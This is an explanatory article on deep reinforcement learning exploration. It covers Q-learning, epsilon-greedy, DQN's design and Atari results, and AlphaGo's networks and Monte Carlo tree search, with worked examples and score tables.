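# Deep reinforcement learning on Atari and Go, and the role of simple exploration

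## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the epsilon-greedy rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that scores the outcome of an action, and the program adjusts its behavior in response, without being told the right action. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, a large adjustable function that can take in raw input such as the pixels of a screen.

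Two results from the company DeepMind made the field famous. The deep Q-network learned dozens of video games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen image and the score. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go programs had played at strong amateur level for years before that (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*), and experts had thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away.

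The Atari and Go systems both had to explore, that is, try actions whose consequences they could not yet predict well. Their methods were simple. The Atari agents usually took the action they estimated to be best and occasionally a random one, and the Go programs searched through possible moves with some added random noise. Researchers had spent decades designing more sophisticated methods of exploration, so the success of these systems raises the question of when simple ones are enough.

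### States, rewards and the Q-function

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the *agent* (the learning program) is in a *state* s and chooses an *action* a. The environment returns a numerical *reward* r and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. The simplest is the *random policy*, which gives every action equal probability in every state.

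The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of its future rewards. Usually researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. If the task ends after a limited number of decisions, called its *horizon* T, the rewards can also be summed without discounting.

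Most of the Atari agents learn a *Q-function*, or action value. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The most useful case is the optimal Q-function, for which the policy that follows is the best possible one. An agent with this function would need no lookahead at all, since the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q-value. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

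Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the environment's randomness, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. In the equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state on.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this equation into a procedure. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and, after each step, moves one of them a little toward what it has just observed:

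Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate of Q(s, a) is 2. The agent takes action a, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the gap is 3.5, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. Repeating the same experience would raise it to 2.665. Because each target depends on the estimated value of the next state, a point scored at the end of a long sequence first raises the value of the last action, and raises the values of earlier actions only on later visits, one step back at a time.

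### Why a learner must explore

The Q-learning update changes only the estimate for the action the agent took, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can get stuck on a poor one. For example, two actions might both start with an estimate of 0, while one gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 10. If the agent tries the poorer action first, that action's estimate rises above 0 and the agent never tries the other. More experience does not help, because all of it comes from the same action.

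In a standard test, a learner chooses 1,000 times among ten actions with noisy payoffs and unknown averages, in each of 2,000 randomly generated problems. A learner that always took the action with the highest average payoff so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. One that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found it.

The problem is more serious when there are many states, because an action also determines which states the agent sees next. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent that reaches only a limited part of its environment learns only about that part and settles on a worse policy. But an agent that concentrates on gathering information gives up reward it could have had. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

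### The epsilon-greedy rule

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest common answer. With probability ε (epsilon) the agent takes a uniformly random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, the "greedy" one. The random draw can also land on the greedy action, so with A actions the probabilities are:

- for the greedy action, 1 − ε + ε/A
- for each other action, ε/A

The Atari joystick allows 18 actions. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability about 0.906 and each of the other 17 with probability about 0.0056. It therefore chooses something other than its current best guess on roughly one decision in eleven.

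Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, attribute the rule's popularity partly to two properties besides its simplicity. It is stationary, meaning that its mechanics do not depend on how learning is going, so a bad stretch of learning does not disrupt exploration and lead to a worse one. It also gives full coverage, meaning that every sequence of actions has a nonzero probability. Coverage matters in theory because Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state-action pair is guaranteed to find the optimal values only if the agent visits every pair infinitely often. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, note that epsilon-greedy meets this condition but does not control how efficiently the agent gathers information.

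The inefficiency comes from a lack of persistence. Any particular run of k exploratory actions has probability (ε/A)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Dabney and colleagues show this on an open grid where the greedy policy walks straight down from the top. At any ε up to 0.5, the agent was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. They add that this is not necessarily a fault. Epsilon-greedy works well when improvements lie close to what the agent already does, which is true in some environments but not in others.

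### Undirected and directed exploration

Epsilon-greedy is a form of *undirected* exploration, a term that dates to Sebastian Thrun's 1992 classification. Undirected methods choose exploratory actions at random, without using information about how well the agent has explored. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, is undirected too. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. For two actions with values 1 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 27% and 73%. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, and at a very high temperature the two become equally likely. Agents that learn a policy directly often use an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that increases with the policy's randomness and keeps the agent from settling on one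 action too early.

*Directed* exploration uses past experience to steer the agent toward states or outcomes about which it has little data. Under one principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent computes a range of plausible values for each action and acts as if the top of the range were true. An upper confidence bound does this by adding to each estimate a term such as c√(ln N / n), where N counts all choices so far, n counts the choices of this action and c is a constant. The term is large for a rarely tried action and shrinks when the agent tries it. An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for reaching novel or uncertain states, such as those the agent has rarely visited or whose consequences it predicted badly. Because this reward feeds into the Q-function, the agent can learn to head for a novel state many steps away.

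*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with two situations that have the same estimated action values but different uncertainty about them. Epsilon-greedy behaves identically in both because it uses only the estimates. Softmax does too, since it considers the size of the gap between the estimates but not their uncertainty. Thompson sampling, a directed method, picks each action with the probability that it is the better one, so its behaviour changes with the uncertainty.

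For a long time the evidence favoured directed methods. Amin and colleagues report early work by Thrun and by Steven Whitehead that found directed methods more efficient, and a 1990 study by Mozer and Bachrach in which plain random exploration was adequate only when there were few states. They also describe a 2016 comparison in random mazes with one good goal and two worse ones, where softmax did best and epsilon-greedy did worst of the strategies tested. If that pattern had held in larger problems, epsilon-greedy should have been a poor choice for Atari, which has an enormous number of possible screens.

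There are reasons it might not carry over. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), directed methods are hard to apply when states are high-dimensional. Counting visits, for instance, provides little information if almost no screen repeats exactly. The same text suggests that epsilon-greedy does well with neural networks because a Q-network's estimates are unstable during training, and this instability itself drives exploration. When the estimates fluctuate, so does the action with the highest estimate. If this is right, a deep agent's behaviour is more varied than ε indicates, because the agent explores through these fluctuations as well as through random actions.

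### Atari and Go as test beds

The Atari work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an open-source emulator of the 1977 console. It presents every game to the agent through the same interface. The agent observes the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and chooses from 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is normally the change in the game's score, and an episode runs until the game ends or a time limit expires. A *frame* is one image from the emulator, which produces 60 per second of game time. A *decision* is one choice of action by the agent, which usually holds each action for four frames and so makes 15 decisions a second.

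To test general competence, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and then ran them unchanged on 50 others. The agents, which predate the deep Q-network, combined hand-designed summaries of the screen with a simple learning rule and epsilon-greedy exploration. They beat trivial strategies, such as random play or holding one action, in 40 of the 55 games. The platform game Montezuma's Revenge already seemed to require planning far beyond these agents. It became the best-known *hard-exploration game*, one in which random play almost never earns reward.

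Scores in different games have different scales, so researchers convert them. The human-normalized score is

100% × (agent's score − random policy's score) / (human's score − random policy's score)

so that random play gets 0% and the human tester 100%. How much this number means depends on the human. Bellemare and colleagues published average scores for a beginner who had never played Atari games, and these allow a check. In H.E.R.O. one of their agents scored 6,459, against 712 for random play and 6,087 for the beginner, which comes to 107%. In Seaquest the same agent scored 665, random play 108 and the beginner 156, which makes 1,160%, although the agent was hardly a master of the game. In Boxing the beginner did worse than random play and the formula breaks down. Bellemare and colleagues did not present these as accurate human benchmarks, and warned that people often play without trying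 to maximize the score and bring prior knowledge that a general-purpose agent lacks.

Averages over many games have the same problem, because a few enormous percentages dominate the mean. In the experiments of Dabney and colleagues, Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network, had a mean of 882% over 57 games after 200 million frames, but a median of 203%. The median is the safer summary, though it completely hides failure on a handful of games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) also found that researchers evaluated agents on the platform in increasingly diverse ways, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

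In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. When both players pass, the one who controls more of the board wins. A player has on average about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. A learning program's only reward is the result, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which comes at the end of a long game. Every game gives a reward, though, because even two random players produce a winner, whereas a random player of Montezuma's Revenge can play for a very long time without scoring a point.

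### The observation and three claims to test

Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind observe that epsilon-greedy, softmax and entropy bonuses are still the most commonly used exploration strategies, and that many successes of deep reinforcement learning, including Atari play, "rely heavily upon these simple exploration strategies". They suggest several reasons. Methods with theoretical guarantees usually do not scale to large problems. The practical alternatives are complex and often perform much worse outside the few domains they were designed for. Simple methods make few assumptions about the task, so they work tolerably well on almost any task.

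Vernade and colleagues largely agree six years later. They describe exploration in deep reinforcement learning as a collection of heuristics and see little, if any, work connecting them to sound theory. But they credit the tree search in AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero with "targeted exploration of promising actions", guided by optimism-based bonuses. Exploration in these systems is therefore directed, at least inside the search.

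The claims that the systems succeeded and that they explored simply therefore need separate evidence. Success means scores relative to a human tester on each Atari game, and match results against top players in Go. The claim about simple exploration fits the Atari agents better than the Go programs, and it needs some care even for Atari if an unstable network also causes exploration.

A third claim is that the systems also relied on a great deal of built-in knowledge and data. If so, crude exploration may be enough only when something else makes up for it. A Go program needs the rules of the game to search ahead. An Atari agent can make up for its inefficiency with more data, since the emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. Vernade and colleagues attribute many of the field's habits to simulators that permit millions of interactions,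 often with no stability or safety constraints. A physical robot cannot collect data so freely, and Amin and colleagues point out that random exploration can mean repeating unsafe actions.

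## How the deep Q-network learned Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of estimates. The combination was old and had a bad reputation. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon trained a neural network largely by playing against itself and came to rival the best human players. Parr (2025) recounts in *DQN and Atari Games* that researchers then spent twenty years trying to repeat this success in other domains. They often got poor policies or network weights that grew without limit, and most of the field returned to linear methods, which estimate a value as a weighted sum of features.

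*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) mentions a widespread belief that Tesauro's success with backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice aid exploration by leading to varied positions however the program plays. The Atari emulator, by contrast, was deterministic. The same actions from the same start always produced the same game, so the variety had to come from the agent.

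The 2013 paper introduced DQN and tested it on seven Atari games. The full version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), tested a larger network on 49. The rest of this section describes the 2015 agent.

### From the screen to action values

A single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so it is not a full state in the Markov sense. DQN therefore uses its last four observations as input. For each observation, it takes the maximum value of each pixel over two successive frames, because some games draw certain objects only in every other frame. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Since the agent sees only every fourth frame, these observations span about a fifth of a second, and the network receives no information about anything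 earlier.

Three convolutional layers process this input. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it in another. The layers have:

- 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving four pixels at a time, which leave a 20 × 20 grid
- 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving two at a time, which leave a 9 × 9 grid
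- 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving one at a time, which leave a 7 × 7 grid

After each layer the network sets negative numbers to zero. The 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers in the last grid feed a layer of 512 units, which feeds the output layer. The network has more than 1.5 million adjustable weights.

The output layer has one unit for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18, and each unit gives the estimated Q-value of its action. DQN therefore computes all the values in one pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as part of the input and had to run the network once per action.

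### The loss and its moving target

In the table version of Q-learning, each update moves one estimate toward a target. DQN instead adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average squared gap between estimate and target:

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

Here E is the average over stored experiences, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. If the episode ended at this step, the target is just r. Mnih and colleagues also clipped the gap to between −1 and 1, so that large errors would not cause large jumps, and clipped the rewards during training. DQN uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away, or just under seven seconds of play, counts for 37% of its full value. A reward half a minute away counts for about 1%.

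The guarantee that Q-learning finds the optimal values applies when the values are stored in a table, where changing one entry leaves the others alone. In a network, every update also shifts the estimates for many other screens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines three ingredients that together can make learning diverge: a function approximator such as a network, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and learning about one policy from data gathered by another. DQN has all three and still succeeds, which the paper calls surprising.

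Mnih and colleagues trace the instability to three causes. First, successive screens are nearly alike, so an agent that learns from them in order sees long runs of almost identical examples. Second, a small change in the Q-values can sharply change the policy, and with it the data the agent collects next. Third, the targets move along with the estimates they are supposed to correct. Experience replay addresses the first two problems, and the target network addresses the third.

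### Experience replay

The agent stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that holds the most recent million. After every four decisions, it draws 32 stored transitions at random and uses them to update the network's weights once. Because the 32 come from different moments, and often from different plays of the same game, they are only weakly correlated.

Replay also breaks a feedback loop in which the network's choices determine the data it learns from. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so its new data come mostly from the left of the screen. If the best action switches to the right, the data switch too, and the network could oscillate or diverge. Sampling from a memory of a million transitions averages the training data over many past versions of the policy.

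The third advantage is that the agent can reuse its experience. It draws 32 transitions for every four decisions, so it uses each one about eight times on average before newer ones overwrite it. This works well for ordinary experience but is not much for a rare event. If a random action led to a reward once, the agent would learn from that event roughly eight times among millions of other samples, and would then have to find it again. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling gives every transition equal importance, and suggest favoring the ones the agent can learn most from.

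### The target network

DQN computes its targets from the older copy θ⁻, called the *target network*, which stays fixed while the main network learns and is refreshed every 10,000 steps. Suppose DQN used the main network instead, and an update raised Q(s, a) by 1 and, because the next screen looks much the same, raised the values there by 1.1. The target would rise by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, so the gap between Q(s, a) and its target would widen. Many such updates can raise the estimates without limit. With the target network, the same update narrows the gap by 1.

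*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that even with both remedies, DQN systematically overestimates values, because the maximum in the target favors estimates that are too high. If 18 actions are all truly worth 0 and the estimates are off by random amounts between −1 and 1, the highest estimate averages 0.89. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. The paper's fix, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value. This change alone raised the median human-normalized score from 93.5% to 114.7%.

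Van Hasselt and colleagues reject the comparison between a Q-network's inflated values and the optimism that directed exploration methods use on purpose. Deliberate optimism favors actions the agent knows little about, whereas these errors appear only after updates, in the face of "apparent certainty". Reducing the errors improved the policies, so even if a Q-network's unstable estimates act as a form of exploration, as has been suggested, this kind of instability did more harm than good on balance.

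### Where exploration enters

Exploration enters the algorithm in one line, the choice of action by the epsilon-greedy rule. Epsilon starts at 1.0, so the agent begins as the random policy. It falls in a straight line to 0.1 over the first million decisions and stays there for the remaining 49 million. (The 2015 paper gives these numbers in "frames", but also gives the total of 50 million as about 38 days of play, which fits only if each one is a decision lasting four emulator frames. van Hasselt and colleagues give the total as 50 million steps, or 200 million frames.)

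The decline in epsilon lasts about 18 hours of game time and produces roughly 550,000 random actions. The long phase at 0.1 produces another 4.9 million. Most exploration therefore consists of isolated random actions, one every two-thirds of a second on average, while the agent otherwise follows its best guesses. By the two-millionth decision, the replay memory has lost the fully random early play and contains only transitions gathered with epsilon at 0.1. The schedule is the same in every game.

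Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about the greedy policy while following another. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time can therefore learn values that don't account for its random actions. For example, suppose there is no discounting and an agent can take a safe path with a reward of 5 or step onto a ledge. On the ledge it has four actions. One earns a reward of 10, and the other three make it fall, for a reward of −100.

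- With epsilon at 0.1, the agent takes the good action on the ledge with probability 0.925 and falls with probability 0.075. Its average return there is 0.925 × 10 − 0.075 × 100 = 1.75, so for this agent, slips included, the safe path is better.
- Q-learning's target for stepping onto the ledge is the *maximum* over the next actions, which is 10. The falls are in the data, but each one lowers only the estimate for the action that caused it. The agent learns that the ledge is worth 10, which is correct for an agent that never slips.

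An on-policy method, which learns the value of the policy it follows, would arrive at 1.75 and choose the safe path. In a network, the policy being learned is less cleanly separated from the policy being followed because the estimates share weights, but the target has the same form. Replay also depends on this separation, because the transitions in memory come from older versions of the policy.

The learned values are for a player that never acts randomly, but DeepMind tested the agent with epsilon at 0.05, which comes to about 225 random draws in a five-minute game. Each test game also started after a random number of idle moves. Both measures made it harder for an agent to score well by replaying one memorized sequence. Mnih and colleagues considered this problem in 2013, when they compared DQN with an evolutionary method that found a fixed sequence of moves exploiting a flaw in the game.

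### Results on seven games and on 49

The 2013 agent had a smaller network, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a layer of 256 units. It used replay but no separate target network, and it trained for 10 million frames. Its epsilon schedule was the same as the one described above. The table gives average scores from Mnih and colleagues. The earlier learners are linear methods with hand-designed features, and the percentages come from applying the human-normalized formula to the other columns.

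| Game | Random policy | Best earlier linear learner | DQN (2013) | Human expert | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
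| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the linear learners in all seven games and the human in three. The paper reports six wins over previous methods because the evolutionary method did better on Space Invaders. DQN's score of 6% relative to the human on Seaquest would be more than 3,000% relative to the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues had recorded.

The 2015 agent outperformed the best earlier learners on 43 of 49 games. On 29 of the 49, it scored more than 75% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours' practice, which was the threshold Mnih and colleagues used for "human-level". In the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues reprint, DQN matched or beat the tester in 23 games. Its median score across games was 93.5% of the tester's, and its mean was 241.1%.

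DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but used the same design, learning rule and settings for all of them. The team had chosen the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider). DQN also passed 75% of the human score in 25 of the other 44 games, so its success was not limited to those five.

### Taking the parts away

Mnih and colleagues also trained versions of DQN with replay or the target network switched off, and one in which a single linear layer replaced the convolutional network. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the average scores:

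| Game | Neither replay nor target network | Target network only | Replay only | Full DQN | Linear layer, with replay and target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay made the largest difference in four of the five games. In Breakout, replay alone raised the score from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it only to 10. In Seaquest, the exception, the target network alone did slightly better than replay alone, and the two together scored well over the sum of their separate scores. The convolutional network mattered as much as replay. When a linear layer replaced the convolutional network, the Breakout score fell back to 3, even though the learner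 kept replay and the target network.

According to the caption in the 2015 paper, the linear learner used both experience replay and a separate target network. The fair comparison is therefore with the full DQN, which scored at least three times as high in every game. Brunskill's slides instead compare the linear learner with a deep network that had neither, and conclude that a deep network by itself sometimes hurt performance.

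These experiments are less thorough than the main results. The runs lasted 10 million training frames instead of 50 million. For each version, the team tried three learning rates, tested the agent every 250,000 frames and reported the highest score. Taking the best of up to 120 evaluations favors unstable agents, whose scores may peak and then collapse. The gaps in Breakout and Enduro are far too large to be explained by this, but smaller gaps, such as 302 against 373 in Space Invaders, are weak evidence of a real difference.

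### Where DQN excelled and where it failed

The scores from the 2015 agent range from nothing to many times the human tester's:

| Game | Random policy | Human tester | DQN (2015) | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
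| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The Video Pinball percentage is inflated because the tester barely beat random play. The Breakout result is a real achievement. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel around the side so that the ball would bounce behind the wall and destroy bricks from there. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) describe this as surprisingly far-sighted in *From Pixels to Actions*.

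The strategy is far-sighted, but it is unusually easy to learn for an agent that explores by isolated random actions, because the agent earns a reward for every brick on the way through the wall. Once it can keep the ball in play, the ball will sometimes break through by accident, and the burst of points that follows raises the estimated value of the positions just before. In one game, the estimated value rose from about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the breakthrough and more than 23 after it.

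In Montezuma's Revenge DQN scored exactly zero, and if the agent never meets a reward in training either, no target ever contains one and the network has nothing to learn from. Mnih and colleagues attributed the difficulty to planning. Games that demand "more temporally extended planning strategies", they wrote, remained a major challenge for all existing agents. This may well be true of the game, but a score of zero cannot show it, because an agent that has never seen a reward has nothing to plan for. (Later systems did eventually solve the game, with very different exploration.)

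The 2013 paper gave a similar explanation for Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, saying that they need a strategy that extends over long time scales. Two years later DQN reached 78% of human level on Q*bert and 121% on Space Invaders, with the same epsilon schedule but a bigger network, a target network and more training. Part of the rise in these percentages comes from a weaker human benchmark. Against the 2013 expert, the new scores would be about 56% and 51%. The raw scores still rose more than fivefold in Q*bert and more than threefold in Space Invaders, so poor exploration cannot have been what kept the earlier scores low in these two games.

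DQN also scored low in some games where reward is easy to find. A random policy earns hundreds of points in Ms. Pac-Man and Asteroids, but DQN reached only 13% of the human level in Ms. Pac-Man and 7% in Asteroids. Possible causes include the short span of its input and the discounting of distant rewards.

### Exploration was never varied

The 2015 experiments show that one method, with fixed settings, learns to play a wide range of games from the screen and the score, and that it fails without replay or without the convolutional network. Every version of the agent used the same epsilon-greedy exploration, so the ablations don't show how much of the success depended on exploration, or whether another exploration method would have done better or worse.

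Double DQN kept DQN's exploration schedule and changed only the learning target. Its human-normalized score rose from 233% to 617% on Road Runner and from 70% to 180% on Asterix, but stayed at zero on Montezuma's Revenge. This is some indirect evidence that, in the two games that improved, epsilon-greedy gathered good enough data to learn a much better policy than DQN had learned.

van Hasselt and colleagues also came close to a direct test. They tuned Double DQN by lowering epsilon during training from 0.1 to 0.01, copying the target network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000, and sharing one bias term among the action values. In a harder evaluation that began from positions a human expert had reached, and with epsilon at 0.001 during the test, the median score rose from 88.4% to 116.7%. They report that each change helped but give no separate figures, so the effect of epsilon is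 mixed up with the rest. The exception was Tennis, where the score fell from 11.0 to −7.8 and they suspected the lower epsilon. For most games, then, a tenth of the random actions seems to have been enough, at least when the agent still began with a period of nearly random play.

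## How AlphaGo and its successors learn, and how they explore

Before every move, AlphaGo and its successors run a search that simulates many possible continuations of the game. They do most of their trial and error inside this search and do not use DQN's epsilon-greedy rule. In training, they also add some randomness to the search and to the moves they play.

DeepMind built AlphaGo and three successors. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, which means playing against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero replaced the rules of the game with a learned model.

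### AlphaGo's policy networks

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned in stages. The first stage produced a *policy network*, a 13-layer convolutional network that assigns a probability to every legal move on a given board. The team trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server, adjusting the weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions not used in training, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

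Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so in the second stage the team copied the network and improved the copy through self-play. They used REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that adjusts a policy directly, without estimating Q-values first. After each game it changes the weights ρ as follows:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. The update makes every move from a won game more probable and every move from a lost game less probable. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and plays the third. With an exaggerated step size, a win would change the probabilities to 31%, 23% and 46%, and a loss to 62%, 31% and 7%. A blunder in a won game gets the same credit as the winning move, so the network learns to tell them apart only because blunders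 occur more often in lost games.

At this stage, the network explores by drawing each move at random from its own probabilities, so it almost never tries a move with a probability near zero. It starts as a copy of the network trained to imitate human players, so its early exploration stays close to human play. In each game it plays against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, which keeps it from adapting too closely to a single opponent.

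The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitates people. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

### The value network

In the third stage, the team trained a *value network*, which predicts who will win from a given position if the improved policy network plays both sides. They first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, after which the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games.

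To vary these games, they drew a random number U between 1 and 450 for each one. The network that imitates people played the first U − 1 moves, the program chose move U uniformly at random from the legal moves, and the improved network played the rest. Only the position right after the random move and the game's result went into the training data.

That random move is the closest thing to epsilon-greedy in AlphaGo's training, but it happens once per game and no policy learns from it. It is meant to include positions that a good player would rarely reach in the value network's training data.

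### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo joins its networks through Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts at the current position, and its branches are possible moves. For each move a in position s the program stores three numbers: the visit count N(s, a), which is how many simulations have gone through the move, the average result Q(s, a) of those simulations, and a prior probability P(s, a) from the policy network. Each simulation has four steps:

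1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows one move after another, using the selection rule below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new position to the tree and asks the policy network for the prior probabilities of the moves there. (AlphaGo does this only after about 40 simulations have gone through a move. The later programs do it at once.)
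3. *Evaluation.* The value network estimates who is winning. AlphaGo also plays a *rollout*, a very fast game to the end between two copies of a small, weak policy, and averages its result with the network's estimate.
4. *Backup.* The program adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each average with the new result.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, since a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck.

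The selection rule picks the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in the position and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well. The second is a bonus that is large for moves the policy network likes and shrinks as the search visits them. It is a relative of the upper confidence bound, but multiplying by the prior means that the search does not treat all untried moves alike.

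The example below shows one selection after 100 simulations. The averages run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The constant c is 1.25, almost exactly its value at this point under the settings in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Since √100 = 10, each bonus is 12.5 × P / (1 + N). The table omits the position's many other legal moves, which have tiny priors.

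| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 72 | 0.58 | 0.086 | 0.666 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.52 | 0.150 | 0.670 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The program selects B, although A has the better average, because it has examined B less. If the simulation through B ends in a position worth 0.3, B's average drops to 0.511, its total falls to about 0.656, and the next simulation goes through A. If the position is worth 0.9, B's total rises to 0.680 and the next simulation goes through B again.

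Move D is untried, so its average starts at 0, and with a prior of 1% its bonus would reach only 0.36 after 800 simulations. The search would never try D, even if it were the best move on the board, so good exploration depends heavily on the priors. AlphaGo therefore takes its priors from the network that imitates people, even though the network trained by self-play is the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest that the search did better with these priors because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

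### How strong each part was

The team tested AlphaGo's parts by playing different versions in a tournament and rating them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. Every version in the table had about five seconds per move. In versions without the policy network, a simpler policy based on local patterns supplied the priors.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
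|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |
| All three, running on many machines | 3,140 |

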